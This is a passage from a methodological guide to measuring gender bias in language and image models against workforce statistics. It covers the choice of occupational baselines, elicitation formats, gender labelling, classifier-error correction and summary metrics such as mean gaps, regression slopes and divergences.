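The first model shows too few women compared with either main category or any mixture of them, so the direction of the gap doesn't depend on the match, but its size ranges from 9 to 69 points. The audit also checked this and found that the direction held even against the figure for janitors. For the second model, even the direction depends on the match. It shows slightly too many women compared with the older combined figure and slightly too few compared with the 2025 one.

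The last row illustrates a risk in the second step of the procedure. People who wash cars and machinery are also cleaners, but the classification groups them with transport workers, separately from janitors. Leaving them out is reasonable because few readers would picture them first. But a researcher should do so deliberately, because the first model's gap disappears when measured against that category.

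The two combined figures differ because both components have changed, and so has the balance between them. To get 46% from 29% and 89%, maids and housekeepers must make up about 28% of the total, but in the 2025 table they make up 37%. Data from Data USA, a website that republishes public statistics, gives a third combined figure of 49.5%. Its *Janitors & building cleaners* lists 2,237,882 people in 2024, 34.5% of them women, and its *Maids & housekeeping cleaners* lists 957,204 people, 84.5% of them women. The percentages in each category are close to those in the 2025 table, but Data USA has over 400,000 fewer maids, enough to lower the average by about five points.

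The audit cites the 2023 table for its figures. A rise from 29% to 36% in two years would be surprising in an occupation of more than two million people, so anyone reusing the 29% figure should look it up again first.

The average also has a more basic problem that better figures wouldn't fix. It suits only a model that depicts both categories of cleaner in proportion to their size. Suppose a generator always depicts a "cleaner" as someone mopping an office corridor, and makes 36% of them women. This matches the gender mix of janitors exactly but is 19 points below the combined figure. A generator that always depicts hotel housekeepers, and makes 86% of them women, would be 31 points above it. The gap therefore mixes up which job the model depicts with which gender it gives to people in that job.

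The average also makes cleaners look nearly balanced by gender, although neither of the jobs it combines is close to balanced. Janitors are mostly male and maids are mostly female. *Newer Is Not Fairer* relies on this average when it presents cleaners as a nearly balanced job for which the generators' errors are especially striking.

The simplest remedy is to use job titles that match the table, such as "janitor" and "hotel housekeeper", and report them separately. If the study has to use "cleaner" because users type that word, raters can sort the pictures or stories by the kind of cleaning they show, and the researcher can compare each group with its own category. Dropping the title is also acceptable, and Kay and colleagues dropped more than half of theirs.

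### Scientist and babysitter

The occupational category that seems to match "scientist" combines fields with very different shares of women. *Newer Is Not Fairer* matched "scientist" to life, physical, and social science occupations, which it put at 48% women. It also noted that women make up about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists.

Between 1% and 18% of the scientists depicted by the image generators in the audit were women. At 18%, the gap is −30 points against the whole group, −57 against psychologists and −2 against physicists. If that generator mostly depicts scientists as physicists, its gender mix may be nearly right for that job. Depicting too narrow a range of sciences would be a fair criticism, but a separate one. At 1%, the gap is still −19 points against physicists, so the most extreme generator shows too few women against all three baselines.

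In the 2025 table, the group is 49.4% women, but about 30% of its members are technicians or research assistants, whom many people wouldn't call scientists. Among the natural scientists for whom the table has a percentage (biological, medical, environmental, chemical and materials, and other physical scientists), the weighted average is 44%. Adding the largest category of psychologists, who are 71.3% women, brings it to 48%. The reasonable readings of "scientist" as a broad term differ by at most about five points, so the choice among them has little effect on a gap of 30 points. The table has no percentage for astronomers and physicists because the survey counts only 24,000 of them, so a researcher who wants to use physicists as the comparison instead has to get the 20% from another source.

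"Babysitter" has no category of its own, so the audit used the figure for childcare workers, 94% women, with the caveat that the prompt may suggest a narrower job. The 2025 figure was 93.2%, so the choice of year makes little difference. The category only partly matches the prompt, however. Childcare workers have a median age of 36, and only about 11% are teenagers. They include nursery staff as well as people who look after children in private homes. The figures also miss many babysitters. A 15-year-old is too young for the survey, and a student who works in a shop all week and babysits on Saturday night is counted as a shop worker.

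Nobody can calculate the share of women among babysitters from this table, so a study that uses the share among childcare workers instead should call it a proxy. A proxy can still support a strong conclusion when the gap is large. If a model made 40% of its babysitters women, that figure would be accurate only if the share among real babysitters were more than 50 points below the share among childcare workers, and there is no reason to expect that. If a model made 85% of them women, the eight-point gap could easily come from using the proxy. It is safest to calculate any average over occupations both with and without the proxy jobs.

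### Which year

The newest table is the natural choice for a study of how a model portrays the present, though last year's would work as well for most jobs. Sixteen of the twenty titles in *Newer Is Not Fairer* correspond to a single detailed occupation in the 2025 table. For thirteen of them, the share of women is within four points of the figure the audit used. Teachers differ by five points, and judges by 16, from 34% to 50.5%. The category that includes judges and magistrates has only 57,000 workers, so a monthly sample of 50,000 households would contain only about twenty of them. The jump could be a real change, a difference in which judicial workers the two figures include, or chance variation in the sample. Florists, at 65% in the audit, have no published share for 2025 because the estimated number of floral designers, 49,000, was too small for the table to give a percentage.

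Comparisons between model versions should use the same workforce table for both. If a researcher measures one version against the 2023 table and its successor against the 2025 table, the gap between the outputs and the workforce figures can shrink even if the outputs stay the same.

In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) measured how far such choices can change a result. They compared the mix of sex, age group and province in a published set of one million synthetic South Korean personas with official counts. They measured distance as half the sum of the absolute differences over all 204 combinations, which is also the largest error the data could contain for any group made up of those combinations.

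The invented population was 1.81 percentage points away from the national register of residents for April 2026, the month the data was released. The same records were 0.56 points away from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The register includes citizens who live abroad, for example to study, and the census leaves them out. The distance from the register also varied by month. It was smallest in January 2025, and by April 2026 the register had changed by more than twice that distance. Reweighting the records to match the official totals for sex, age group and province cut the variation between months to about a fifth of what it had been.

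Song and Hong did not examine occupations, and these distances of about one point are small beside a choice that moves the cleaner gap by 60 points. But they would matter for a developer who claims that a set of personas matches the population to within a point, because whether that claim is true can depend on which official count is used. The documentation of the Korean data names the country's statistical service as a source but does not identify the tables, their dates or the population they cover. Song and Hong ask providers to disclose all of these, and any audit that uses workforce shares should report the same details.

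### Which country

The prompt "a photo of a nurse" doesn't specify a country, and researchers have mostly used figures from the United States. That is defensible for a product with mainly American users, but the choice should be recorded with the others. When a prompt specifies a place, the figures should come from there. Otherwise, the language of the prompt or the location of the users can guide the choice, and figures from a second country are a good alternative for the last step of the procedure.

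National sources differ in how they count workers. Britain's Office for National Statistics and France's statistical institute, INSEE, run household labour surveys broadly like the American one. Statistics Norway relies heavily on registers, in which employers report the people they pay. A register avoids the sampling error that makes survey figures for small occupations unreliable, but it contains only the jobs that employers declare.

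Job categories also differ between countries. The International Labour Organization maintains a common scheme, the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), whose current version sorts all jobs into 436 detailed groups. Norway's national classification follows ISCO closely. Britain, France and the United States use their own classifications, and statisticians publish tables for converting between these and ISCO.

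Conversion can't restore a distinction that a national scheme doesn't make or makes differently. The American scheme groups hotel housekeepers with people who clean private homes and puts office cleaners elsewhere. ISCO groups hotel and office cleaners together and has a separate group for domestic cleaners. The British scheme has a single category called "cleaners and domestics". This solves the problem above for a study in British English, because the official category is about as broad as the everyday word. A difference between the American and British figures for cleaners could also come entirely from how each country defines its categories.

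### Work that official figures miss

Official figures use labour statisticians' definitions of jobs, which exclude some of the people in stories and pictures. The American survey, for example, leaves out the armed forces, so its table has no workforce share for "soldier".

Unpaid work is the largest omission. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 38,000 unpaid family workers in 2025, among more than 163 million employed people, because the term covers only those who help in a family business or on a family farm. Looking after one's own children or an elderly parent doesn't count as employment. If a prompt asks for "a carer", a researcher can match it to personal care aides, who are 79.8% women, but that figure covers only people who do the work for a living. Including relatives who provide care requires another source, such as a survey of how people spend their time.

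Informal work is harder to count. Cash payments count as pay under the American definition, so a cleaner who takes cash is included if the household reports the job. Some households won't report it, because of taxes or immigration status. The same bureau's figure for people who work for private households fell from 649,000 in 2024 to 580,000 in 2025, and the survey can't show how many more went unreported. In many poorer countries, most workers have informal jobs. A household survey can find at least some of them, while a register of declared employees would give the gender mix of only a minority of workers.

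Workers missing from the figures distort a base rate only if their gender mix differs from that of the workers counted. Suppose the American survey misses 300,000 domestic cleaners, 95% of them women. Adding them would raise the share of women among maids and housekeepers from 86.4% to 87.9%, which is hardly worth correcting. It would raise the share among maids and janitors combined by twice as much, from 54.9% to 57.9%, because maids would also make up more of the total.

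## Getting a model to show its assumptions and recording gender

A researcher who has the workforce figures needs model outputs to compare with them. An elicitation is a way of prompting a model so that its output shows an assumption about gender. The choice of format matters because the same model may favour women for a role in one format and men in another. The table shows six common formats, with a nurse as the example.

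| Elicitation | Sample prompt | What the researcher records | Like ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | "I have a friend who is a nurse." | The chance that the next word is "he", "she" or "they" | No |
| Ambiguous pronoun | "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late." Who was late? | Which job the model links to "she" | No |
| Asking outright | "Who typically works as a nurse?" | The model's stated view | Partly |
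| Structured persona | "Generate a profile for: nurse in the United States", with a field for gender | The entry in the gender field | Yes, for designers and researchers |
| Open story | "Write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a nurse." | The main character's gender | Yes |
| Image | "Generate an image of a nurse taking a patient's temperature." | How the person looks | Yes |

### What each format measures

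Sentence completion is the quickest method, because a researcher who can see a model's probabilities for the next word can read off the chances of "he" and "she" without collecting hundreds of stories. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022) put 20 of the most female-dominated and 20 of the most male-dominated jobs in the US labour figures into 50 templates each. It needed so many templates because wording alone can shift the result, as it can in image prompts. In early trials, active-voice phrases such as "gave me suggestions" tended to produce male pronouns.

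Half of their templates were indirect, like the one in the table, and half asked for the gender outright ("Picture a nurse. What is the nurse's gender?"). For the mostly male jobs, Llama 2 7B gave men 89.6% of the probability in the indirect templates but 73.5% when asked outright. The model and the jobs were the same, so the 16-point difference comes from the format.

Some studies record only the most likely pronoun, which discards most of this information. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists only that pronoun for ten open models. For the eleven occupations from accountant to cashier, two Gemma models favoured "he" every time, a 7B OLMo model favoured "she" for ten, and a 70B Llama model favoured "they" for ten. The list doesn't show whether "she" beat "he" by one percentage point or ninety.

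Tests with ambiguous pronouns measure a model's preference between two jobs, however the researcher builds the sentences. A model that links "she" to the nurse rather than the doctor hasn't produced a share of women among nurses, so the researcher can't subtract a workforce share from the result. When "she" could refer to either, nobody can tell which is meant, so Sivakumar and colleagues treated "Unknown" as the correct answer. Most of the models they tested showed more bias on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones. Because published tests can leak into training data, *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) used 15 new sentence patterns instead of the WinoBias sentences and printed only one of the four versions of each.

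A direct question about gender can concern a group or one unspecified person. "Who typically works as a nurse?" is about a group and has a correct answer, so "mostly women" demonstrates knowledge. *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2024) instead used sentences about one person, such as "Financial manager oversees budgeting and financial planning", and told the model to determine the subject's gender. The sentence contains no clue, so "male" or "female" is a guess. Repeating the question doesn't reveal the workforce share the model has learned. If a job is 60% women, a model that has learned this figure and always gives its best guess will answer "female" 100% of the time.

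Structured personas nearly always include a gender because the format requires one. Van der Linden and colleagues had models fill in seven fields for each invented worker, including name, age, gender and salary, and had to discard and regenerate fewer than 1% of the responses. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same gender, and Gemini 89%. But the gender field draws attention to gender and forces a choice the model might otherwise have avoided. In a randomised check, Zheng and colleagues found that requiring demographic details changed the mix of characters, by amounts that varied by model and attribute.

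Open-ended stories give the model more freedom and reveal less about the purpose of the test. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for "a story opening and setting, including the full name of the main character", specifying only the character's occupation. They collected 75 stories from each model for each of 106 occupations, each in a new conversation. Typically, between 65% and just over 80% of the main characters were women. In stories by GPT-2 XL, an older model without the later training for helpfulness and safety, 82% of the main characters were men.

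### Whether artificial tests predict realistic ones

People ask chatbots for bedtime stories, and product designers ask them for invented customers, but hardly anyone asks a chatbot to complete "accountant is". Artificial formats like this would still be useful if they predicted results in realistic ones. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do.

The artificial tests were WinoBias questions and short completions. The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories, user personas and simple texts for people learning English. Bias was measured in three ways: distance from an even gender split, tilt towards men, and agreement with the stereotype of each job. Of three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three measures in the artificial tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of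 task and measure, while a model picked at random would be expected to be the least biased in three.

Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a good result on personas is little evidence of how a model will do on bedtime stories. The experiment covered only seven models, all now old, and can't show that artificial tests never predict anything. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who draws conclusions about stories from pronoun tests. An auditor should test the format the product will be used for, or several formats if the use isn't known.

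### Asking and generating in four countries

A World Bank team has made the most detailed comparison of what models state about a role and what they generate. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 695 adults through Facebook Messenger: 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and only 30 in the United States. Respondents said who most often performs each of 22 roles in their country, including 12 occupations and 10 household activities, such as shopping for groceries. Answers ranged from −2 ("almost always" men) to +2 ("almost always" women).

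The survey therefore measures beliefs about who does a job, which may differ from the facts. Kazemi and colleagues checked it against labour statistics where they could. For the 12 occupations, the American answers correlated with the US figures at 0.95, which is high for 30 people. The Indian answers correlated with India's labour survey at only 0.42. For five formal jobs (doctor, teacher, legislator, secretary and engineer) the Indian correlation was 0.89, and the disagreement was concentrated in informal work, where official surveys tend to miss women. Undercounting is a plausible explanation, but with only five jobs, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.89 correlation runs from about 0.04 to 0.99. Kenya and Nigeria had no comparable occupational statistics, so the survey's answers about jobs in those countries are unchecked. The respondents were also younger, more urban and better educated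 than their countries' populations.

GPT-5.1, four general open models, and three models adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria then performed two tasks. In the direct task, each model stated who typically performs a role in a given country. In the generation task, it produced media about someone in that role, such as the script of a short video about an American doctor. GPT-4o-mini converted the direct answers to the survey's scale and recorded the main character's gender in the media. A man scored −2, a woman scored +2, and an output with no single character or no clear gender scored 0.

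The direct answers of the five general models tracked the local surveys well, with an average correlation of 0.81. Across all eight models, scores in the generated media were 0.72 points lower, meaning more male (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10). The scale has four points between all men and all women, so this equals 18 percentage points. Six of the eight models moved significantly towards men. The only one to move towards women was UlizaLlama3, a Kenyan model whose developers had tuned it on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers.

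Part of the shift may come from the scoring, because a direct answer of "most often women" scores +1 while a woman in a script scores +2. When Kazemi and colleagues also reduced the direct answers to three values, the shift fell to 0.54 and was only borderline significant under their strictest test (p = 0.053).

The shift was largest in three of the four local languages. The table converts the average scores to percentages of men.

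| Country and language | Men, direct answers | Men, generated media | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% | −1.36 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% | −1.27 |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% | −0.64 |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% | −0.44 |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% | −0.39 |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% | −0.37 |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% | −0.30 |
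| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% | −0.23 |

An audit in English alone would have missed most of this. However, all four English rows in the table have exactly 51.3% men in the generated media, which would be an odd coincidence for four separate sets of scripts. This suggests that all four rows use the same English outputs, pooled over the four nationalities. If so, they can't show whether naming a country changes the characters' gender.

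The local-language rows also change two things at once. Kazemi and colleagues translated the media prompts completely, but in the direct questions they translated only the role description and left the instructions in English. It is safer to compare the media prompts in Hindi and English, where the difference is still 33 points.

Grammar may account for some of that. The Hindi word for "person" is grammatically masculine, so the sample Hindi prompt contains masculine verb forms. The sample Hausa prompt is about Nigerians in the plural, so it may have produced more scripts without a single main character, which score 0 and pull the average towards the middle. Some languages make it hard to leave gender open. *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Italian job titles are rarely neutral. A prompt about a nurse must use either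 "infermiere" or "infermiera", and the model may follow that grammar.

Between the direct answers and the media, 15 roles moved towards men and seven towards women. Primary school teachers went from 7% men to 38%, and people playing with children went from 17% to 63%, while legislators fell from 86% men to about two-thirds. Kazemi and colleagues point out that the direct answers for the seven roles that moved towards women were already male enough to leave little room for a further shift. That explains why those roles didn't become more male, but not why they became less so. The media were more male on average than the direct answers, but less sharply divided by role.

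These results seem to conflict with the stories of 2025, in which most main characters were women. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the roles, nationalities, languages and methods of recording gender account for the difference. Language can't be the whole explanation, since about half the characters were men even in their English scripts. The mix of roles is a more likely explanation, because ten of their 22 roles were household activities, while the 2025 stories were all about occupations.

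Kazemi and colleagues also added instructions to the media prompts. Asking for balanced representation across genders made most models overshoot towards women, and GPT-5.1's correlation with the local surveys fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Asking for realistic demographics gave no reliable improvement. Many commercial products add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, so an audit of a product should include these instructions.

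### Images from 13 models

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) gave 13 image generators the same 75 prompts, each describing a person at work without stating a gender. A third of the jobs were stereotypically male, a third stereotypically female and a third neutral. Each generator was to make one picture per prompt, and ten refusals left 965 pictures.

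| Type of job | Men in pictures | Men in US workforce | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | +11.9 |
| Neutral | 68.3% | 49.8% | +18.5 |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | +5.5 |

On average, the pictures show a higher share of men than the workforce in all three groups of jobs, and the excess is largest in the neutral jobs. Contreras concludes that the generators amplify the stereotypes in the labour data, which is true for the male jobs. For the female jobs, the paper describes the pictures as having 5.6 points fewer men than the workforce, but the sign is wrong, because men make up 22.5% of the pictures and 17.0% of the workforce. The evidence that the generators exaggerate both kinds of stereotype is therefore weak.

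Individual generators differ from that average. Runway's Gen-4 showed men in 96% of the male jobs and 4% of the female ones, so it did exaggerate in both directions. Its overall share of men was 46.7%, which looks balanced only because the two errors offset each other. Amazon's Nova Canvas showed men in 64% of the male jobs and 37.5% of the female ones, a much smaller difference than in the workforce.

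The workforce figures in this study are less reliable than the picture counts. Contreras asked four language models to look up the statistics and took the median for each job. The models' answers for a job typically varied by about four points, so the 5.5-point difference for female jobs could partly be lookup error. Contreras helped develop the commercial software that wrote the prompts and judged the pictures. Because the study used only one picture per prompt, it can compare groups of jobs but can't estimate any generator's output share for a single job.

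### Recording gender

A gender field in a persona gives the gender directly. For stories and pictures, a human annotator or an automated tool has to judge what gender the person appears to be.

First names are a convenient clue to a character's gender. Chen, Zhan and colleagues ran each main character's name through software that estimates how often people with that name are women, and excluded names that were almost exactly balanced. The resulting labels matched hand labels for 98.77% of 3,000 stories. The researchers had rejected pronouns because a story may have several characters and because a first-person narrator says "I". However, a name's gender can depend on the country. For example, Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States.

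Lum and colleagues counted pronouns, recording a man if more than half of the gendered pronouns in an output were male and a woman otherwise. This works well for a short persona about one person, but in a bedtime story about a nurse and her grandfather, the grandfather's pronouns count too. Ties are recorded as women, so the results lean slightly towards women.

A language model can use the whole text to identify whose gender to record. Kazemi and colleagues compared their model's labels with those of two people on 160 outputs. On the 71 outputs for which both people named the same gender, the model's labels matched theirs 97.2% of the time. The two people agreed on only 83.1% of all the outputs, mainly because it was often unclear whether the text showed a gender. Both people also worked from English translations. Yoruba and Swahili pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she", so a translator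 has to pick one, and this check wouldn't reveal a habit of picking "he".

The instructions given to such a classifier also affect the gender it records. Zheng and colleagues told theirs to use only explicit evidence and never to infer gender from a name. If the nurse in a story is named Maria and the story uses no pronouns, their method records no gender, while a method based on names records a woman.

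To record gender in pictures, researchers use human raters, models that interpret images, or face-analysis software, which finds a face and labels it from its features. This software can't label a surgeon whose mask hides most of the face, and its error rate may vary with skin tone and age. Contreras used a model that labelled each person only as "a man" or "not a man", so a figure in a full protective suit could get the same label as a woman. The model's labels matched a human rater's on 135 of 140 pictures, and most of the mismatches were pictures with unclear cues, such as a hidden face.

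### Apparent gender and outputs without one

All these methods record apparent gender, the gender a reader or viewer would infer. As Contreras notes, a generated person has visual cues that people interpret as male or female, but no gender identity. Agreement among human raters is therefore a reasonable test of a label for an invented person. It isn't enough for photographs of real people, such as image search results, because the raters could all be wrong about someone's gender.

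The labour statistics record the sex that a member of the household reported, so apparent gender is only a proxy for it. The proxy fails for non-binary people. A story can state that a character is non-binary, but a picture can't reliably show it, and the US occupation table has no such category. Models seldom mention non-binary gender unprompted. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that none of 22 models spontaneously used a newer pronoun such as "xe" for any occupation.

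"They" is harder to interpret, since it can refer to a non-binary person or leave gender open. Chen, C R and colleagues counted it with explicitly non-binary answers in a third category. That is better than dropping it, though the combined figure can't separate the two meanings.

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about a nurse. In 60 the nurse is a woman, in 20 the nurse is a man, and 20 don't specify the nurse's gender. There are several ways to calculate the share of women from these counts.

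- Dropping the 20 gives 60 out of 80, or 75%.
- Counting each of the 20 as half a woman gives 70%. Kazemi and colleagues' score of 0 has this effect.
- Counting all 20 as men and then all 20 as women gives a range from 60% to 80%.

The 75% is the natural figure to compare with the workforce share, because everyone in the labour statistics has a recorded gender. But it describes only the stories that show a gender, so the researcher should report the 20% alongside it. For some models, very few stories would show a gender. If 90 of 100 completions use "they", eight use "she" and two use "he", dropping the 90 gives a figure of 80% women based on only ten outputs. It would be more accurate to say that the model usually leaves gender open.

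How researchers treat outputs without a single identifiable main character doesn't always matter. When Kazemi and colleagues dropped all such outputs, their shift went from 0.72 to 0.74.

### Correcting for classifier errors

A classifier that is right most of the time can still give a misleading share of women. Suppose it correctly labels 95% of women and 90% of men, and a generator makes 1,000 pictures of engineers, of whom 200 are women. The classifier labels 190 of the women and 80 of the 800 men as women. The total is 270, so a true share of 20% appears as 27%.

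In general, let $p$ be the true share of women, $q$ the share that the classifier reports, and $s_w$ and $s_m$ the proportions of women and men it recognises. Then

$$q=p\,s_w+(1-p)(1-s_m)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$p=\frac{q-(1-s_m)}{s_w+s_m-1}=\frac{0.27-0.10}{0.95+0.90-1}=\frac{0.17}{0.85}=0.20$$

The formula is easier to remember as a change of scale. This classifier would report 10% women if there were none and 95% if there were only women, so its results can only fall within that 85-point range. A reading of 27% is 17 points above the bottom, or a fifth of the range, so the corrected share of women is 20%.

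Classifier errors make very male and very female jobs look more mixed than they are. If a model never shows a female carpenter, this classifier still reports 10% women. Women make up 3.1% of carpenters in the US workforce, so the model appears to show too many women by about seven points, when it actually shows too few by about three. The errors cancel only when two-thirds of the people shown are women. A study that doesn't correct for these errors can therefore miss both exaggeration and modal output.

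To make the correction, a researcher needs separate recognition rates for women and men, but many papers report only overall accuracy. Overall accuracy still limits how large the error can be. If the classifier misclassifies 1.2% of outputs, as with the names in the 2025 stories, the share of women can't be off by more than 1.2 points for a similar mix of outputs. At the 90.5% agreement in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, the error could be several points.

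The classifier's recognition rates for women and men should come from hand-labelled outputs of the same kind as those in the study, with enough women and men to estimate both. Small errors in these rates change the result. If the classifier recognises 88% of men instead of 90%, the corrected share of women among the engineers is 18%, and if it recognises 92%, the share is 22%. A corrected share below zero means either that the rates don't fit these outputs or that the true share is very small and chance has pushed the estimate below zero.

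When the classifier can also return "no gender", the two rates no longer describe all its errors. The researcher can drop those outputs and apply the formula to the rest, but only if the classifier returns "no gender" equally often for women and men. If it does so more often for women, for instance because a generator puts them in the background, the corrected share of women will still be too low.

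## Calculating how far outputs depart from the base rate

For each job, a researcher can subtract the share of women in the workforce from the share in the model's outputs. A study of forty jobs also needs a way to summarize these differences, and the common summary measures can give different results about which of two models is further from the workforce.

### Women among nurses and nurses among women

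The subtraction only makes sense if both percentages are shares of the same group. For example, about 88% of registered nurses in the United States are women, but only about 4% of employed women are registered nurses.

A prompt that names the job and leaves gender open gives a share of women among nurses, which can go straight into the subtraction. Some studies do the reverse. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, complete "The woman works as a ..." and "The man works as a ..." 7,000 times each. Counting the completions gives the share of nurses among women and the share among men. (It also showed that GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of work: eight jobs made up half of the women's completions, against sixteen for men.)

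To get from these shares to the share of women among nurses, the researcher also needs the share of women among all workers:

$$P(\text{woman}\mid\text{nurse})=\frac{P(\text{nurse}\mid\text{woman})\,P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{nurse}\mid\text{woman})\,P(\text{woman})+P(\text{nurse}\mid\text{man})\,P(\text{man})}$$

Data USA's *Registered nurses* lists 3,103,360 women and 432,151 men in the job in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 76.0 million employed women and 85.3 million employed men that year. Nurses were therefore about 4.08% of employed women and 0.51% of employed men, and women were 47.1% of all workers. The formula gives

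$$\frac{0.0408\times 0.471}{0.0408\times 0.471+0.0051\times 0.529}\approx 0.878$$

*Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024), a study of how texts mention workers' gender, starts from the number of women in a job divided by the number of workers in all jobs. For nurses, this is 1.92%. Dividing it by nurses' share of all workers (2.19%) gives the share of nurses who are women, 88%. Dividing it by women's share of all workers (47.1%) gives the share of working women who are nurses, 4%.

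A study like Kirk and colleagues' needs the conversion even if it pools its completions, because sending equal numbers of "woman" and "man" prompts creates an artificial workforce that is half women. If GPT-2 had matched the 2024 figures exactly, the 14,000 completions would have contained about 286 female nurses and 35 male ones, or 89.0% women instead of 87.8%. Kirk and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each group's result by its share of the real workforce and dividing by its share of the prompts. The factor is 47.1/50, or 0.94, for women and 1.06 for men. The researcher then rescales the two results to add up to 100%.

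For gender alone, this correction never exceeds three percentage points, because women are close to half of all workers. It becomes large for small groups, so Kirk and colleagues needed it when they combined gender with ethnicity. They matched 44 of GPT-2's 50 most frequent jobs to US categories and found that the model mostly reproduced the real imbalances. Where it didn't, it tended towards an even split.

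### Average gaps

The remaining measures are easiest to compare using a small invented example, in which three models write stories about five jobs whose workforces are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% women.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Job 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Model A (exaggerates) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Model B (shifts towards women) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
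| Model C (equal shares) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Let $m_j$ be the output share of women for job *j* and $w_j$ the workforce share. The signed gap for the job is

$$g_j=m_j-w_j$$

Some papers subtract in the opposite order. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) subtracts women's share of the images from their share of the workforce, so a positive number means the images show too few women.

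The mean gap is the average of the signed gaps over all *n* jobs, and the mean absolute gap is the same average with the minus signs removed:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_j \qquad\qquad \text{MAG}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j |g_j|$$

The mean gap is the right measure of whether a model shows too many or too few women overall. It is +10 points for Model B and zero for Models A and C. Model A's gaps (−10, −30, 0, +30 and +10) cancel out, as do Model C's (+40, +20, 0, −20 and −40), even though almost none of Model A's jobs are mixed and all of Model C's are.

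The mean absolute gap measures how far a model's output for a typical job is from its comparator, in either direction. It is 16 points for Model A, 10 for Model B and 24 for Model C. Errors in opposite directions no longer cancel, but the measure doesn't show which direction they go. Model B would also score 10 if it showed 10 points too few women in every job.

Both averages count every job equally, so a job with 60,000 workers affects the result as much as nursing, which has 3.5 million. Equal weighting suits a study of how a model treats occupations. To study how the model portrays the workforce as a whole, the researcher can weight each gap by the number of people in that job.

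### A line through the jobs

A regression fits a straight line to the output shares:

$$m_j\approx a+b\,w_j$$

The slope, *b*, measures exaggeration as the number of percentage points by which the output share rises for each extra percentage point of women in the workforce. The slope is 1.5 for Model A, 1 for Model B and 0 for Model C, whose output share is the same for every job. A slope between 0 and 1 means the model makes jobs look more mixed than they are.

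The intercept, *a*, is the output share that the line predicts for a job with no women in it. It's tempting to treat the intercept as the shift, but for Model A it is −25 and for Model C it is +50, and neither model is shifted. The problem is that 0% lies at the edge of the data, where a tilted line is far from the workforce figures for reasons that have to do with its tilt. A better choice is to measure the gap in the middle, at a job with 50% women:

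$$g_j\approx s+(b-1)(w_j-50)$$

Here *s* is the gap at the 50% job. It comes out at 0, +10 and 0, as it should.

The choice of midpoint matters. At a job with 36% women, Model A's line gives an output share of 29%, a gap of −7 points, while Model C's gap is +14 points. A reader who took these gaps for shifts would conclude that Model A underrepresents women and Model C overrepresents them.

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know whether a model puts the jobs in the right order, from the most male to the most female. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each share with its rank and calculates the ordinary correlation between the ranks:

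$$\rho=\frac{\text{cov}(R_m,R_w)}{\sigma_{R_m}\,\sigma_{R_w}}$$

Here $R_m$ and $R_w$ are the ranks in the outputs and the workforce, and each σ is a standard deviation. Model B gets a perfect 1 despite being wrong about every job. Model A gets 0.95 because it ties jobs that differ in reality. Model C doesn't order the jobs, so its correlation is undefined. A rank correlation can miss large errors, as it does with the salaries that van der Linden and colleagues collected along with their personas. The four models ranked jobs by pay in roughly the real order, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.80, but GPT-4's median salary for chief executives was 132% above the official figure, and Gemini's was 1,425% above it.

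### Divergence and entropy

Divergences compare whole sets of shares, so they also work with three or more categories. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the outputs *P* from the workforce *Q* is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{g}P(g)\log_2\frac{P(g)}{Q(g)}$$

where *g* runs over the genders. It measures how much the outputs would surprise someone who expected the workforce shares, in units called bits. In Job 2, Model A makes everyone a man when 70% of workers are men, which gives $\log_2(1/0.7)$, or 0.51 bits.

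The order of *P* and *Q* matters. If the workforce comes first, the calculation for the same job divides the real 30% of women by an output share of zero, and the divergence is infinite. A single job in which a model never shows a woman would then outweigh all the others. Shrestha and Srinivasan could put their target first because they used a model's scores, which are almost never exactly zero, whereas counts of stories or pictures often are.

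The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each set of shares with the average of the two. *The Resume Paradox* (2023), which uses it to compare the wording of men's and women's CVs, writes it as

$$\text{JSD}=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

With base-2 logarithms, the measure ranges from 0 to 1, the scale Zheng and colleagues used. It is suitable for measuring how far apart two sets of shares are, even when some shares are zero.

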